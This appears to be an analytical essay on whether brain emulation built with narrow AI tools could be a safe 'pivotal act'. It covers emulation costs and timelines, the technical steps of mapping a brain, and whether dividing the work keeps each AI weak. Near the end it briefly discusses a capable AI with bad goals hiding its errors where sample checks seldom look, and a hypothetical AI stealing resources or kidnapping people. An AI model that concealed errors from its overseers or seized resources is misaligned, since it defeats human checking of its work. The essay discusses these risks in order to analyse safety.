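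A team that does 50 to 250 researcher-years of work a year is a useful research group, but it would not change what the outcome depends on. At the memo's rate of $200 an hour for a senior knowledge worker, $17.5 billion would pay more than 40,000 people to work full time. Emulation would still let a laboratory copy its best researcher fifty times, which hiring cannot do. But copying does not give anyone centuries to think, and those centuries were the reason for calling the example pivotal.

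Bensinger's version depends more on the number of copies than on extreme speed. Two thousand copies would take 40 million H100-equivalents, which is djbinder's estimate of all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2026.

No one has achieved even five times human speed, which is a calculated figure. Both the memo and Schons's essay cite a simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai with as many neurons as a human brain, and report that it ran at 1/120 of real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on 14,012 GPUs, one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times, and 118.8 seconds at 30 times. The 1/120 figure is therefore the slowest case. The memo assumes that neurons fire between one and five times a second, so 1/65 is the fairer comparison.

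The Fudan model was also much simpler than an emulation would be. The team estimated the wiring statistically from brain scans of one of its members, which show bundles of nerve fibres but not individual synapses. Neurons in the simulated cortex had an average of 1,000 inputs each, while real ones can have 10,000. The strengths of the synapses never changed, so the model could not learn, and its time steps were a full millisecond. However, each GPU had only 16 gigabytes of memory, a fifth of what an H100 has. Going from 1/65 of real time to five times real time would take a 325-fold speedup, and the model would also be more demanding.

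Chips will be cheaper by the time anyone has a brain to run on them. If costs fell a hundredfold, an emulation would cost $400 an hour, about what a senior professional charges, and each hour would produce between one and five hours of human thought. That would solve the cost problem but help less with speed, because signals would still take time to travel between chips. A far more compact computer might allow much higher speeds, and Arbital's genie could perhaps build one. But the speed that makes emulation decisive would then depend on the genie's mastery of molecular machines, its most dangerous ability, which a project using only weak tools would not have.

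Another way to gain speed would be to train an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by Joe Carlsmith that the brain's useful work needs only about a thousandth of the computation that a biophysical model does, so the speedup may be large. djbinder thinks a network could probably learn to copy a person's next few seconds with fairly little computation, but doubts that it could follow how somebody's beliefs develop over the months or years that research takes. Such a network would also be a simulation rather than a strict emulation, since it would reproduce what the brain does by other means. There would therefore be less reason to trust it to behave like the original person in new situations.

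### Would emulation come before AGI?

Let E be the year a useful emulation would arrive by default, s the number of years AI tools save, and A the year AGI arrives. Emulated researchers can influence how AGI turns out only if E − s < A.

Schons's optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It assumes that scientists first emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, then a mouse in the 2030s. Schons says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* attributes to Anders Sandberg another forecast, with a median arrival year of 2064.

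Forecasts for AGI are mostly much earlier. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said to expect it within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Earlier that year djbinder thought AGI would probably come within five to ten years. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a much later median forecast, 2050, from a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. The panel's definition is demanding, since an AI must outperform the top tenth of human experts on 90% of non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

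Company leaders' recent forecasts have a good record, though leaders have an interest in sounding confident. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. AI experts underestimated progress, and professional forecasters underestimated it even more. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor gives a range of 2028 to 2035, although the pattern may not hold for forecasts longer than six months.

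The table shows how many years AI tools would have to save for emulation to arrive in the same year as AGI. It uses 2048 for Schons's "late 2040s".

| Default year of emulation | AGI in 2029 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 (Schons, optimistic) | 19 | 13 | none |
| 2064 (Sandberg's median) | 35 | 29 | 14 |
| 2098 (Schons, with the longest delay) | 69 | 63 | 48 |

If AGI comes in 2029, scientists using weak AI would have to do about 22 years of work in less than three, even on the most favourable default timeline. djbinder estimates that emulation would take 7 to 20 months even with the help of a superintelligence, because cells have to grow, tissue has to soak in chemicals, and somebody has to check the method on a mouse before using it on a person. Experiments on how neurons behave and change would take 3 to 12 months, the mouse 2 to 4 months, and the human scan another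 2 to 4, and these steps largely have to follow one another. Tools that delivered emulation by 2029 would have to be nearly as effective as a superintelligence, so it would be odd to call them weak.

With AGI in 2035, the project would need to go about two and a half times as fast as Schons expects. This is less fanciful, but AI would have to speed up most of the work, not only the parts that suit it. If half of the 22 years went on steps that AI could not shorten, the project would still take 11 years even if everything else were instant, and emulation would arrive in 2037. Schons expects extraordinary gains from AI in some places but doubts that they will multiply across a project with dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work is handling tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows.

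Emulation would also have to arrive early enough before AGI for the emulated researchers to do something useful. If they need w calendar years, the condition becomes E − s + w < A. Suppose alignment requires fifty years of sequential thought. At 10,000 times human speed, this takes less than two days, so w hardly matters. At five times human speed, it takes ten years, so the tools would have to save ten more years than the table shows.

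The forecasts may also be for the wrong kind of emulation. Schons expects scientists to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be generic, without any particular person's memories. But Arbital's example requires fifty trained researchers. A generic brain would presumably have to grow up and study first, and at five times human speed, 25 years of upbringing and education would take five years. According to the memo, most experts' dates are also for running a brain for a few seconds, far less than a working life.

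Schons took up brain emulation mainly hoping to reduce the risks from AI, but is now less certain that it would help, because AI has developed so quickly. The memo's author thinks emulation could matter for safety mainly if governments agree to hold AGI back, which would move A instead of E.

### The chips could run a stronger AI

Some people reject the whole plan because they think computers able to run human minds could already run something more capable. A human mind is only one of many programs such a computer could run, and probably not the best one. It evolved to run on cells rather than chips, and much of it handles things like digestion and balance. They conclude that superhuman AI will exist before emulation does.

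Taken literally, this does not follow. By the memo's count, the world already has enough chips for about 2,000 emulations but lacks a brain map and an accurate model. Even with enough hardware, somebody has to discover the program to run on it, and scientists could conceivably learn to copy a mind before anyone works out how to build a better one. People first flew without copying a bird, but it could have happened the other way.

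The practical version of the objection is harder to answer. According to djbinder, the 20,000 chips that run one emulated person could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Unless the person is more than a thousand times better at research than each copy, a rival who uses the same chips for AI gets more research done. Arbital compared its fifty researchers with human competitors working at human speed. By the 2040s the competitors would be using AI, which would not be limited to 10,000 times human speed or any other speed emulations could reach. For emulation to give a decisive lead in research output, it would have to arrive while AI was still clearly worse than people at research, and that period could be short.

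An emulated researcher could be valuable despite the poor output if people had better reason to trust it than an AI. An accurate copy of a decent person would want roughly what decent people want, and nobody knows how to give an AI such goals reliably. djbinder is not persuaded, arguing that an emulation with slight errors might be effectively drunk or insane, since common drugs and small genetic differences noticeably change how people think and feel. Even a perfect copy would face circumstances that no person has faced. Developers can also examine a language model's inner workings in more detail than any human's, and will have put far more effort into testing it.

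The two sides disagree about AI alignment more than about brains. If developers can inspect and test an AI well enough to trust it with alignment research, they don't need emulated people. Yudkowsky argues from the assumption that they can't. If so, an emulated researcher with human values would be very valuable even if it were slow and expensive, but it would still have to finish its work before somebody else ran an untrustworthy AI on the same kind of chips.

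### Brain scans could lead to dangerous AI

Arbital lists uploading among potential pivotal acts and a brain scan among existential catastrophes. In the catastrophe, a complete scan, detailed enough to show the tiny packets of chemicals inside synapses, allows researchers to work out the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum. They soon build an AI on the same principles but without human values.

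Some opponents of emulation research think this outcome is more likely. They argue that a complete emulation would contain everything that makes a person clever and humane, but that long before scientists can build one, they will have good models of some parts of the brain, perhaps including how the cortex learns. An AI company could take such a model, enlarge it far beyond the size of a human cortex, and train it for some other purpose. On this view, the research does harm from the first real progress onward and does good only if it succeeds completely.

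They have considered ways around this and find them inadequate. Scientists could in theory copy a brain atom by atom without understanding any of it, but no known method comes close, and every practical shortcut requires understanding how some part works. Scientists could also leave out the rules by which the brain learns, which are probably the dangerous part, but an emulation that cannot form new memories or ideas would be no more useful than existing language models. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data makes the problem worse, because it is easier to train a model to perform well than to work like a human brain. The result may be capable but only partly human. A secret project might keep its findings to itself, but it would need many specialists for many years, and those who changed jobs could take the findings with them.

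There is demand for the results. In a 2023 essay, *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, the leader of the Fudan simulation presented such work as a route to AGI.

The memo finds the danger small, at least for modest spending. Few of the ideas behind modern AI came directly from neuroscience, and hardly any of the recent ones did. On this basis djbinder estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. But Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $30 billion would bring AGI forward by most of a year. The effect may also not be proportional, because the opponents expect the danger to appear when neuroscience finally succeeds. Neuroscience's small contribution to AI so far is weak evidence about how much it would contribute once it was close to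 success.

Some brain maps are riskier than others. One researcher who agrees that a full emulation project would be dangerous still supports mapping whole brains. The cortex has much the same structure throughout, so a small sample reveals most of what a complete map would, and scientists have already mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A complete map would add the most in the regions behind innate drives such as hunger and affection, where thousands of small groups of cells each do something different. Knowing how these groups produce kindness in people might help researchers make an AI kind. This is a reason to study those regions first, but it doesn't make emulation safe, because an emulated researcher would also need a working cortex.

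If research on emulation brings AGI forward by x years, the condition for emulation to help becomes E − s + w < A − x. When AGI is three years away, brain research has no time to contribute to it, so x is close to zero, but emulation also has no chance of arriving first. The risk of speeding up AGI is greatest when AGI is decades away, which is also when emulation looks most promising. Under the panel's date of 2050 for AGI and Schons's date of 2048 for emulation, emulation arrives two years before AGI. A project that brought AGI forward by three years would lose that lead unless it also sped up emulation.

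## Which parts of emulation can a weak AI do?

Weak AI can bring emulation forward only by speeding up the steps that hold it back. It can take over a task if people can give it enough correct examples and can tell good results from bad ones. It cannot make chemicals soak into tissue faster, and nobody can train it on a task that has no solved examples. The roughly ten steps of emulation, from preserving a brain to testing the finished model, differ greatly on these points.

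### Preparing the tissue

Mapping starts by turning a whole brain into pieces that a microscope can image. Technicians pump preservatives through the blood vessels, remove the brain and cut it up. For an electron microscope, they stain the tissue with heavy metals and slice it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. For expansion microscopy, the sections can be about a thousand times thicker. Technicians embed each one in a gel that swells in water, expanding the tissue up to 24 times in each dimension. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this takes four to five days from preservation to imaging, most of it spent waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in.

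Even a 16-fold expansion multiplies the volume by 16³, or 4,096, so a human brain of 1.2 litres would become almost 5,000 litres of gel. Laboratories could prepare many pieces in parallel, but the chemistry would still take several weeks however many people and robots worked on it.

Technicians judge the result by checking the images for tears, folds and missing sections. Damage to even a few sections can make it impossible to follow an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, which passes through 50,000 sections per millimetre if each is 20 nanometres thick. Narrow AI can learn to spot damaged sections because existing brain maps contain plenty of examples. Improving the chemistry is much harder to automate, since each trial of a new recipe takes days and examples accumulate slowly.

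### Imaging

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Allowing for downtime, each one images 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of them, running continuously at the higher rate, would take about four years, or 80 microscope-years, to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. To finish in four years, a project would need some 48,000 microscopes. Only a handful of facilities now have more than one or two of this class. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, the microscopes would cost between $24 billion and $480 billion, and maintenance would cost about as much again.

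Expansion microscopy is slower now but could become far cheaper. LICONN (Tavakoli et al., 2025) expands tissue about 16-fold and images it with an ordinary light microscope. It imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years.

The microscope causes this slowness, not the tissue preparation. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, costs $175,000 to $250,000 and records 946 million voxels a second, 56 times as many as LICONN's 17 million, but its images are much too coarse for tracing neurons. Nobody has yet built an instrument that combines LICONN's resolution with ExA-SPIM's speed, but one would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. At ExA-SPIM's price, the 16,000 microscopes needed to scan a human brain in a year would cost $2.8 billion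 to $4 billion, plus the cost of staff, chemicals and buildings.

AI is useful in imaging, but its role is small. At two bytes per voxel, the images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. A compression program can shrink electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace. That would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, which a very large data centre could hold. The scan's speed still depends mainly on how many microscopes the project can buy.

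### Tracing neurons

Software then has to reconstruct the neurons from the images. It first aligns each image with the next. The best programs leave real misalignments in as few as 0.06% of image pairs, but at that rate an axon that crosses 50,000 sections still passes through about 30 misalignments.

A second program groups the voxels that belong to the same cell. Before such programs existed, people traced neurons by hand, which took about 11 hours per neuron in early dense reconstructions. Google's flood-filling network, which is widely used, starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outward until it reaches the cell's membrane. In the male fruit fly's nervous system, this method produced roughly 90 million fragments from 160 trillion voxels, though the animal has only 166,000 neurons.

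Most fragments are harmless scraps, but many are pieces of neurons that the software has wrongly split. It also merges some separate neurons into one. Wrong merges generally take people longer to repair than wrong splits, so developers tune the software to leave doubtful pieces apart. Narrow AI thus already does the tracing. It is trained on neurons that people have traced or corrected, and it is limited by image quality and the human labour needed to repair its mistakes.

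### Proofreading

Proofreading turns fragments into whole neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) reports that 29 experts proofread the male fly over three years, for a total of about 44 person-years, or around half an hour per neuron. Mammals are much harder. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports 1,046,656 corrections to the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex by September 2024. By the following January, the consortium had cleaned up the axons of only about 2% of the neurons. Proofreading the local branches of a single large mouse axon takes about 40 hours.

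In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years of 2,000 hours each. This estimate is very rough. For the cortex, 3.5 hours per neuron may be too low, because many neurons extended beyond the sample and the experts didn't have to trace them further. It may be too high for the cerebellum, which contains 69 billion of the brain's neurons, most of them very small.

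*Autoproof* (Huang, Katz et al., 2025) automated part of this work for the male fly, using a small neural network to decide whether two fragments belong to the same neuron. The network takes a cube of the image about one micrometre across, centred on the place where the fragments might join, and labels showing which voxels belong to which fragment. It outputs a score for merging them. The network was trained on 40,000 decisions that proofreaders had already made by hand and tested on another 20,000.

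The proofreaders had accepted one proposed merge in five, so about 20,000 out of 100,000 proposals would be correct. In the tests, the program could find 90% of the correct merges while 90% of those it selected were correct. A proofreader who checked only the 20,000 highest-scoring proposals would therefore find 18,000 of the correct merges with a fifth of the work.

The team then ran the network on about a million loose fragments that nobody would have had time to examine. Proofreaders checked a random sample of 2,000 proposed attachments, and the researchers set a threshold at which they expected fewer than 3% to be wrong. The software attached 200,000 fragments without further review, and up to 6,000 of those attachments may be wrong. People attach about 200 fragments a day, so this saved about four years of one person's work. The share of synapses for which the map identifies both neurons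 rose by 1.3 percentage points.

PATHFINDER, Google's proofreading program, works with larger pieces. It generates many ways of assembling the fragments, and a separate network scores whether each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report an 84-fold gain on high-quality images of mouse tissue, but caution that it still needs to be confirmed on other tissue and microscopes.

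Researchers have improved this kind of shape-scoring network by adding computer-generated neuron fragments to its training data. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates realistic pieces of mouse axons and dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's input, as 3D point clouds. Adding millions of these pieces reduced the remaining split and merge errors by 4.4%, which Google Research estimates would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain.

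If 4.4% of the remaining work takes 157 person-years, all of it would take about 3,600. Schons puts PATHFINDER's speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, which gives nearly the same total, 3,700 working years for 500 cubic millimetres. That is a large project but a possible one. In 2023, before these tools, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million to image and $7–21 billion to proofread. Dividing the proofreading estimate by 84 gives $83–250 million, so proofreading would no longer cost much more than imaging.

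A human brain would still need too much proofreading. An 84-fold gain reduces 150 million working years to 1.8 million, and scaling up the mouse figure by volume gives almost 9 million. A thousand proofreaders do only 10,000 working years in a decade, so the software would have to cut the work by a further factor of 180 to 900. Schons reports that many experts expect to solve proofreading soon, but Huang and colleagues think tracing is unlikely to stop needing manual correction in the near term.

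Training data are plentiful because every correction a proofreader makes can serve as a training example. For *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue and trained a single network on them. An earlier benchmark, *ConnectomeBench* (2025), traces the use of neural networks to recommend corrections back to 2017, so the field has had years to improve its tools without making them more general. Autoproof's only input is a piece of tissue about the size of a bacterium. Neither it nor a generator of axon shapes can make plans or deceive its operators.

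Another approach makes neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers inject viruses that cause each neuron to produce its own random combination of proteins, which serves as a barcode. Software can then match two pieces of a neuron even when it cannot follow the fibre between them. E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit research organisation, estimates that its barcodes are over 750 times more varied than earlier colour-based labels. In a test on mouse hippocampus, the barcodes improved automatic tracing eightfold compared with a single colour. But viruses delivered through the bloodstream currently reach only 5–20% of brain cells, and they must do so while the animal is alive. Using this method on a human would mean altering genes throughout the person's brain before death.

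### Identifying molecules at synapses

Because electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules at a synapse, technicians treat expanded tissue with glowing antibodies that attach to particular proteins. This produces a map of molecules laid over the wiring diagram. Researchers have shown more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain by repeatedly staining and imaging it.

Narrow AI can replace some of the staining. LICONN images the stained proteins and the structure of the tissue together, which gives perfectly aligned training data with little extra effort. Networks trained on this data accurately predicted the position of certain synaptic proteins from the structure alone, in tissue they had not been trained on. This works only for proteins that leave a visible trace in the structure, and somebody has to stain each of them at least once.

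Nobody knows how many kinds of molecules an emulation needs. Schons mentions that it could be hundreds. If each round of staining showed five, a hundred would take 20 rounds, and technicians would have to image the entire brain 20 times. Neuroscientists would want to know which molecules matter before committing to this, and they can't learn that from more staining alone.

### Recording live activity

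If the map and the recordings are to come from the same animal, recording has to come before all of this. It measures the activity of each neuron over time in a living brain, preferably during behavior that researchers want to study. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) puts the largest recordings at about 2% of the neurons in a mouse, 1% in a fruit fly and practically none in a human.

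Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Electrodes go deeper, but they damage tissue and record few neurons. In people, researchers mostly record from patients who are having brain surgery or testing an implant. One team inserted high-density probes into the brains of eight surgical patients and recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Schons thinks nobody may record a whole mouse brain until late this century, if ever.

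Once the signals are recorded, software has to work out which neuron produced each pulse and correct for the brain's movement with every heartbeat and breath. Researchers can check the results against a fine glass electrode sealed onto a single cell, which measures that cell's voltage very precisely. Narrow AI is well suited to these tasks, but they do not increase the number of neurons that an instrument can reach.

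The shortage of neural recordings is severe. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2024 count of about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals in open archives. The neurons in one human brain together accumulate that many neuron-hours in about a seventh of a second. In their report's summary, Zanichelli and colleagues identify experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

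### Fitting neuron models

Modellers used to adjust a model's parameters, such as synapse strengths and firing thresholds, by hand until the model matched the recordings. Some newer simulators calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error, then adjust all the parameters together, much as in training a neural network. Modellers check the result against recordings they didn't use for the fitting.

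A good match between the model's activity and the animal's does not prove that the model's settings are right, because different settings can produce the same activity. Experimenters can rule out many wrong settings by switching the same neurons on or off in the animal and the model and comparing the responses. They can do this with animals such as worms and mice, but not with a living person.

AI can predict neural activity well without any biological detail. Wang and colleagues (2025), as described by Zanichelli and colleagues, used 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films of natural scenes. Their model has separate networks for what reaches the mouse's eye and for its behaviour, a large shared core, and a final layer that converts the core's output into the activity of individual neurons. The team trained the core on data from eight mice,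 then kept it fixed and retrained only the outer parts for each new animal. The resulting models predicted responses to unfamiliar films more accurately than networks trained from scratch on one mouse. The artificial neurons also responded most strongly to the same positions and orientations in the image as their real counterparts.

The model is narrow and useful, but it is a simulation. Its core does not follow the mouse's wiring, so there is little reason to expect it to respond correctly if somebody removes a connection. It also needs many recordings. Even for the worm, with its 300 neurons, researchers estimate that a highly predictive model of this type would need nearly ten times as much data as exists.

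To emulate a human brain, modellers will have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape, connections and molecules. There is some evidence that this can work. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope and found that larger ones were reliably stronger. An artificial neural network could learn many such relations in small animals, where researchers can measure both the structure of neurons and their behaviour. Nobody has shown that these relations are enough to set up an emulation of a whole brain, or that relations learned in a fish hold in a human.

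### Finding update rules

An emulation that learns also needs update rules, which are equations that predict how neurons and synapses change after particular activity. Researchers would derive these rules from records of such changes, and have already derived some. Under the best-known rule, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. This rule misses effects that depend on how often neurons fire or whether they fire in bursts, but more elaborate rules capture some of those effects.

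To collect more data, experimenters can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, preserve them and examine their molecules. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and the examination destroys them, so it reveals each cell's state at only one moment. Robots can tend many dishes at once, and narrow AI can read the images. But these cells live in artificial conditions, and researchers have no good way to watch the same synapses change across a living brain for weeks. So they lack both examples with known answers to train an AI on and a reliable way to test its answers.

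### Assembling and checking

Once programmers had a map, neuron models and update rules, they would combine them into one running program and connect it to a simulated body. Some of the parts exist, including fast physics simulators from robotics and several programs for simulating neurons. But most computational neuroscience still runs on one chip or a small cluster, and emulating a human brain would take many thousands of chips. Much of the software also updates every synapse at every time step. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives could reduce the computation by orders of magnitude, but few programs for these chips fully support this.

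Programmers can test each component in the usual ways, and coding assistants can speed up their work. Assembly is the only step where the AI that helps most today is not narrow, since these assistants are general language models with knowledge of many subjects besides programming.

Checking the assembled emulation means comparing it with the animal. In ZAPBench, a test based on a zebrafish larva, a model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity and predicts the next 30 for over 70,000 neurons. A computer can score the predictions instantly. Since small errors grow over time, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed accepting any deviation smaller than the brain's own variation between repeated trials. Others would judge the emulation by its behaviour, such as whether a simulated fly evades a threat as a real one does.

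A brain model can pass one test and fail another. Researchers at the Allen Institute built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and 179,000 simpler ones, and its firing rates resembled those in living mice. A later study compared the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex and found that the model's pattern was wrong. Correcting it required changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas. Neuroscientists have not agreed on which tests would be sufficient, and they would have no recording of a whole human brain to compare an emulation with. Testing whether an emulation learns properly over several months would also require observing a living animal or person for that long.

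### Sorting the steps

| Step | Input → output | How people check it | Cheap training data? | Main limit | Least AI that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing tissue | Brain → thin or expanded sections | Look for tears, folds and gaps | For spotting damage, but not for better recipes | Chemistry and equipment | Narrow: damage detector |
| Imaging | Sections → images | Measure sharpness, look for gaps | Yes | Number and speed of microscopes | Narrow: image compression |
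| Tracing | Images → fragments of neurons | Proofread a sample | Yes | Image quality, labour of correction | Narrow: image segmentation |
| Proofreading | Fragments → whole neurons | Second proofreader | Yes, hundreds of thousands of decisions | Labour | Narrow: merge and shape scoring |
| Identifying molecules | Stained tissue → molecules at each synapse | Compare with stains held back from training | Yes, for proteins already stained | Rounds of staining, not knowing which molecules matter | Narrow: predicting stains from structure |
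| Recording activity | Living brain → activity over time | Electrode on a single cell | Some | Physics and surgery | Narrow: separating and cleaning signals |
| Fitting neuron models | Map and recordings → settings for each neuron | Predict new activity and responses to stimulation | Only in small animals | Data; for humans, missing theory | Narrow for small animals, unknown for humans |
| Finding update rules | Changes in neurons → equations | Predict later changes in living tissue | No | Missing theory and biological time | Unknown |
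| Assembling | Map, models, rules and body → running program | Software tests | For code, but not for whole emulations | Engineering labour, missing parts | General coding assistant |
| Checking | Emulation and animal → measure of faithfulness | No agreed standard | Little | Recordings, missing standard | Narrow for scoring, unknown for choosing tests |

Narrow AI already does most of the tracing and a growing share of the proofreading. It can also clean up recordings, predict some stains and fit models of small animals. These tasks have many solved examples, and people can check the results by sampling them. The tools are passively safe by a wide margin, and they have improved through better data and design rather than broader abilities. Mapping a human brain would require much better proofreading than these tools provide today, but it wouldn't obviously require a different kind of AI.

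Tissue preparation, staining, imaging and recording all require physical work, which limits their speed. Money can partly overcome this limit by paying for thousands of microscopes to run at once, and AI might help engineers design faster ones. But people still have to build and run the microscopes, the chemistry takes weeks, and living brain tissue is opaque, which limits optical recording regardless of funding or software.

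Nobody knows how to find adequate update rules, set up a human-sized model without recordings of most of its neurons, or show that a human emulation is faithful. Assembly depends on these steps too, since programmers need the update rules to finish an emulation that can learn. We cannot yet say how capable an AI would have to be to do this part of the work.

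## Does dividing the work keep every AI weak?

Arbital's genie has to be extremely capable because it does everything itself, from working out how to scan a brain to building the scanner. A laboratory could instead use a separate tool for each step and leave the planning to people. In this *decomposition reply* to Yudkowsky, emulation divides into subproblems, and a passively safe AI can solve each of them.

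Let an act a consist of parts a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Let J be the *joining work*, which means choosing the parts, setting what passes between them, and fitting the results into a working whole. If a separate AI does each part, the most capable AI in the project needs a capability of only

max(r(a₁), r(a₂), …, r(aₙ), r(J)).

Anything people do without AI counts as zero. A pivotal act is weak if this maximum is below d, even if a single AI that did the whole job would be far above d.

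If capability lies on a single scale, dividing the work gains nothing. An AI that can do the hardest part can also do all the easier ones, so a single AI doing everything wouldn't need to be stronger than the specialist for the hardest part. The reply works only if an AI's abilities can differ widely, so that it can be superb at tracing neurons but hopeless at planning, or if joining the parts together is the most demanding work and people do it.

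For every part that people hand to an AI, they must be able to

- specify it, by saying what goes in and what should come out,
- check the output, or at least a fair sample of it, and
- obtain enough training examples at a price they can afford.

Researchers must also combine the parts themselves or find a passively safe AI to do it. Proofreading meets these conditions, but the search for update rules does not, because researchers lack both the examples and a reliable test. One such part is enough to spoil the plan, because its tool would be dangerous even if all the others were harmless.

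### Volume and insight

Yudkowsky reasons that if people cannot perform an act, an AI that makes it possible must think of things they cannot. This argument doesn't distinguish tasks that take too much labor from tasks that require knowledge nobody has. Proofreading a map of the human brain by hand might take 150 million working years, although a trained proofreader can make any single decision involved. People cannot write down adequate update rules because nobody has worked out what the rules are, and hiring a million more people with the same knowledge might not help.

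There is too much proofreading for people to do, but they already understand the task, so an AI can do it by being fast, cheap and accurate. Finding the update rules requires new insight, and only that kind of task needs an AI whose thinking goes beyond that of its operators. Yudkowsky's usual example, burning the world's GPUs, requires both a large volume of work and new insight, which may be why he does not separate them.

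The distinction also affects how well people can check an AI's work. *AGI Ruin* argues in points 28 to 30 that people could not check the output of any AI that performs a pivotal act. An AI that is smarter than its operators in some field will consider options that would not occur to them, and its actions will affect a world that nobody fully understands. If the act is one people cannot already perform, the AI's plan must also rest on facts they do not know. Yudkowsky concludes that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

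That conclusion doesn't account for how much work an AI can do. A programmer who reassessed Yudkowsky's list in 2026 gave the example of finding security flaws. AI systems were by then much better at this than the programmer because they could do more, such as reading an application's entire source code and testing dozens of unusual cases overnight. The programmer would still have understood almost everything they did if the systems had explained it step by step.

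A proofreading program is even easier to check. It decides whether two fragments belong to the same neuron, and a wrong answer damages only the map. But checking every decision would use up the time the program saves, so people check a sample, which can miss rare mistakes. If a program makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 decisions, a random sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. A human brain map would require billions of decisions, so the finished map could contain hundreds of thousands of these mistakes.

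Errors scattered at random might do little harm. They would do more if the program regularly cut one rare type of connection, so proofreaders would have to sample each type of cell separately. Sampling also depends on the program not trying to hide anything. A capable AI with bad goals could put its errors where people seldom look. Proofreading programs cannot plan, so they cannot do this. Checking by sample therefore works partly because the tools are passively safe.

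### Small tasks in large projects

Paul Christiano expects early powerful AI systems to contribute to research in a similar way. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he predicts that developers will train them on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine the resulting abilities in large collaborative projects. Many people would take part at first, and AI would gradually take over more of the work.

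Elsewhere Christiano applied this view to emulation, writing that Yudkowsky's stories about an AI building nanotechnology or brain emulations did not reflect how automated research was likely to look. He found it entirely plausible that many kinds of limited systems could greatly accelerate research, and thought Yudkowsky had a weak basis for claiming to know what such systems could not do. He also complained that Yudkowsky expects the future to be too simple, arguing that a realistic account of what AI does in 2030 would be about as complicated as an account of what people did in 2020.

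This is a fair explanation of why a divided project is hard to describe in advance. But if nobody can describe the plan, it is also hard to check whether any part of it needs a dangerous AI.

Christiano's prediction has held up well. Developers now train AI on huge numbers of short tasks, and scientists and programmers use the resulting AI in longer projects that they direct. However, developers usually put all these abilities into one general model. His prediction supports the idea that an AI can help with a large project without practising the whole of it, but it does not show that the AI will be weak.

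Whether training on separate tasks keeps abilities separate is disputed. The programmer who reassessed Yudkowsky's list thinks recent experience contradicts the comparison with red and blue cars, because AI companies spend billions of dollars training models in particular skills, and the models improve much faster at those skills than at anything else. A critic replied that companies can push one skill only slightly ahead of the others, and that large gains come from improving a model at everything. A third participant had thought this kind of training might improve models at everything, and became slightly less worried about the pace of AI when the general improvement was smaller than it might have been. These observations concern general models, whereas a small network trained only on images of brain tissue has no broad abilities for the training to improve.

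### A collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the most detailed account of dividing work among AI systems. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single mind. Each service performs some task, and some services develop new ones. Together they could do everything people expect of AGI, but no single system would need goals beyond finishing its own task.

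One of Drexler's examples is medical research. In an earlier paper, a MIRI researcher had imagined telling a superintelligence to cure cancer, and warned that it might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating medical research, or even cancer research, as a single task for an AI to learn. The work includes designing experiments, modelling cells, managing projects, dividing money among competing proposals and treating patients. Different systems would do different tasks, and ethics rules and regulators would still require human oversight of the riskiest tasks.

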